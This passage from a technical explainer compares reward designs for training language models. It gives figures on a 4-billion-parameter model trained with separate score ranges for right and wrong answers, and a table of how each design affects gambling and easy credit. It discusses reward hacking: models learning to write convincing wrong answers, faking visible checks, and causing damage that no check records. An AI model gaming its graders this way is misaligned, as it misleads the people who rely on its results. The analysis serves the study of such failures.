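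This limits the reward for looking good, but most of the jump remains. In the ten-check task, the sure plan earns at most 0.05, while the fair gamble averages at least 0.45. With ranges four times as wide, the sure plan earns at most 0.2 and the gamble averages at least 0.3.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 62.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.3% when trained on the program's verdicts alone and 56.4% when trained on the reward model's scores alone. Ranking the wrong answers contributed more than ranking the right ones. The narrow ranges worked best on problems whose answers were easy to check, so the most accurate version there was also one of those that favoured gambling most.

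Narrow ranges may also offer less protection than they seem to. On the hardest problems, every attempt in a group is often wrong. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels out the effect of the narrow range, so a model could again learn to write convincing wrong answers.

### The designs compared

The table summarises how each design would affect an agent that can't reliably pass all ten checks.

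| Design | Fair gambles | Easy credit | Damage that no check records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process credit only after a right answer | Favoured, because the pass mark returns | Blocked for wrong answers | Discouraged only slightly, if the judge notices the risky step |
| Answer credit only after a fully valid process | Favoured if their steps are valid | Blocked, including for lucky guesses | Discouraged if the judge rejects the risky step |
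| Target credit only if protected tests pass | No lead, unless they put protected tests at risk | Blocked for gains that break old features | No effect |
| Baseline subtracted, floor at zero | Favoured if they risk the free checks | Blocked for free checks | No effect |
| Baseline subtracted, no floor | No lead | Almost unchanged | No effect |
| More weight on hard checks | Favoured | Reduced | No effect |
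| More weight on hidden checks | No lead, if hidden checks are no harder | Reduced for faked visible checks | No effect |
| Partial credit first, pass/fail later | Favoured by the end | Available early, then blocked | No effect |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong answers | Favoured | Limited to a narrow range | No effect |
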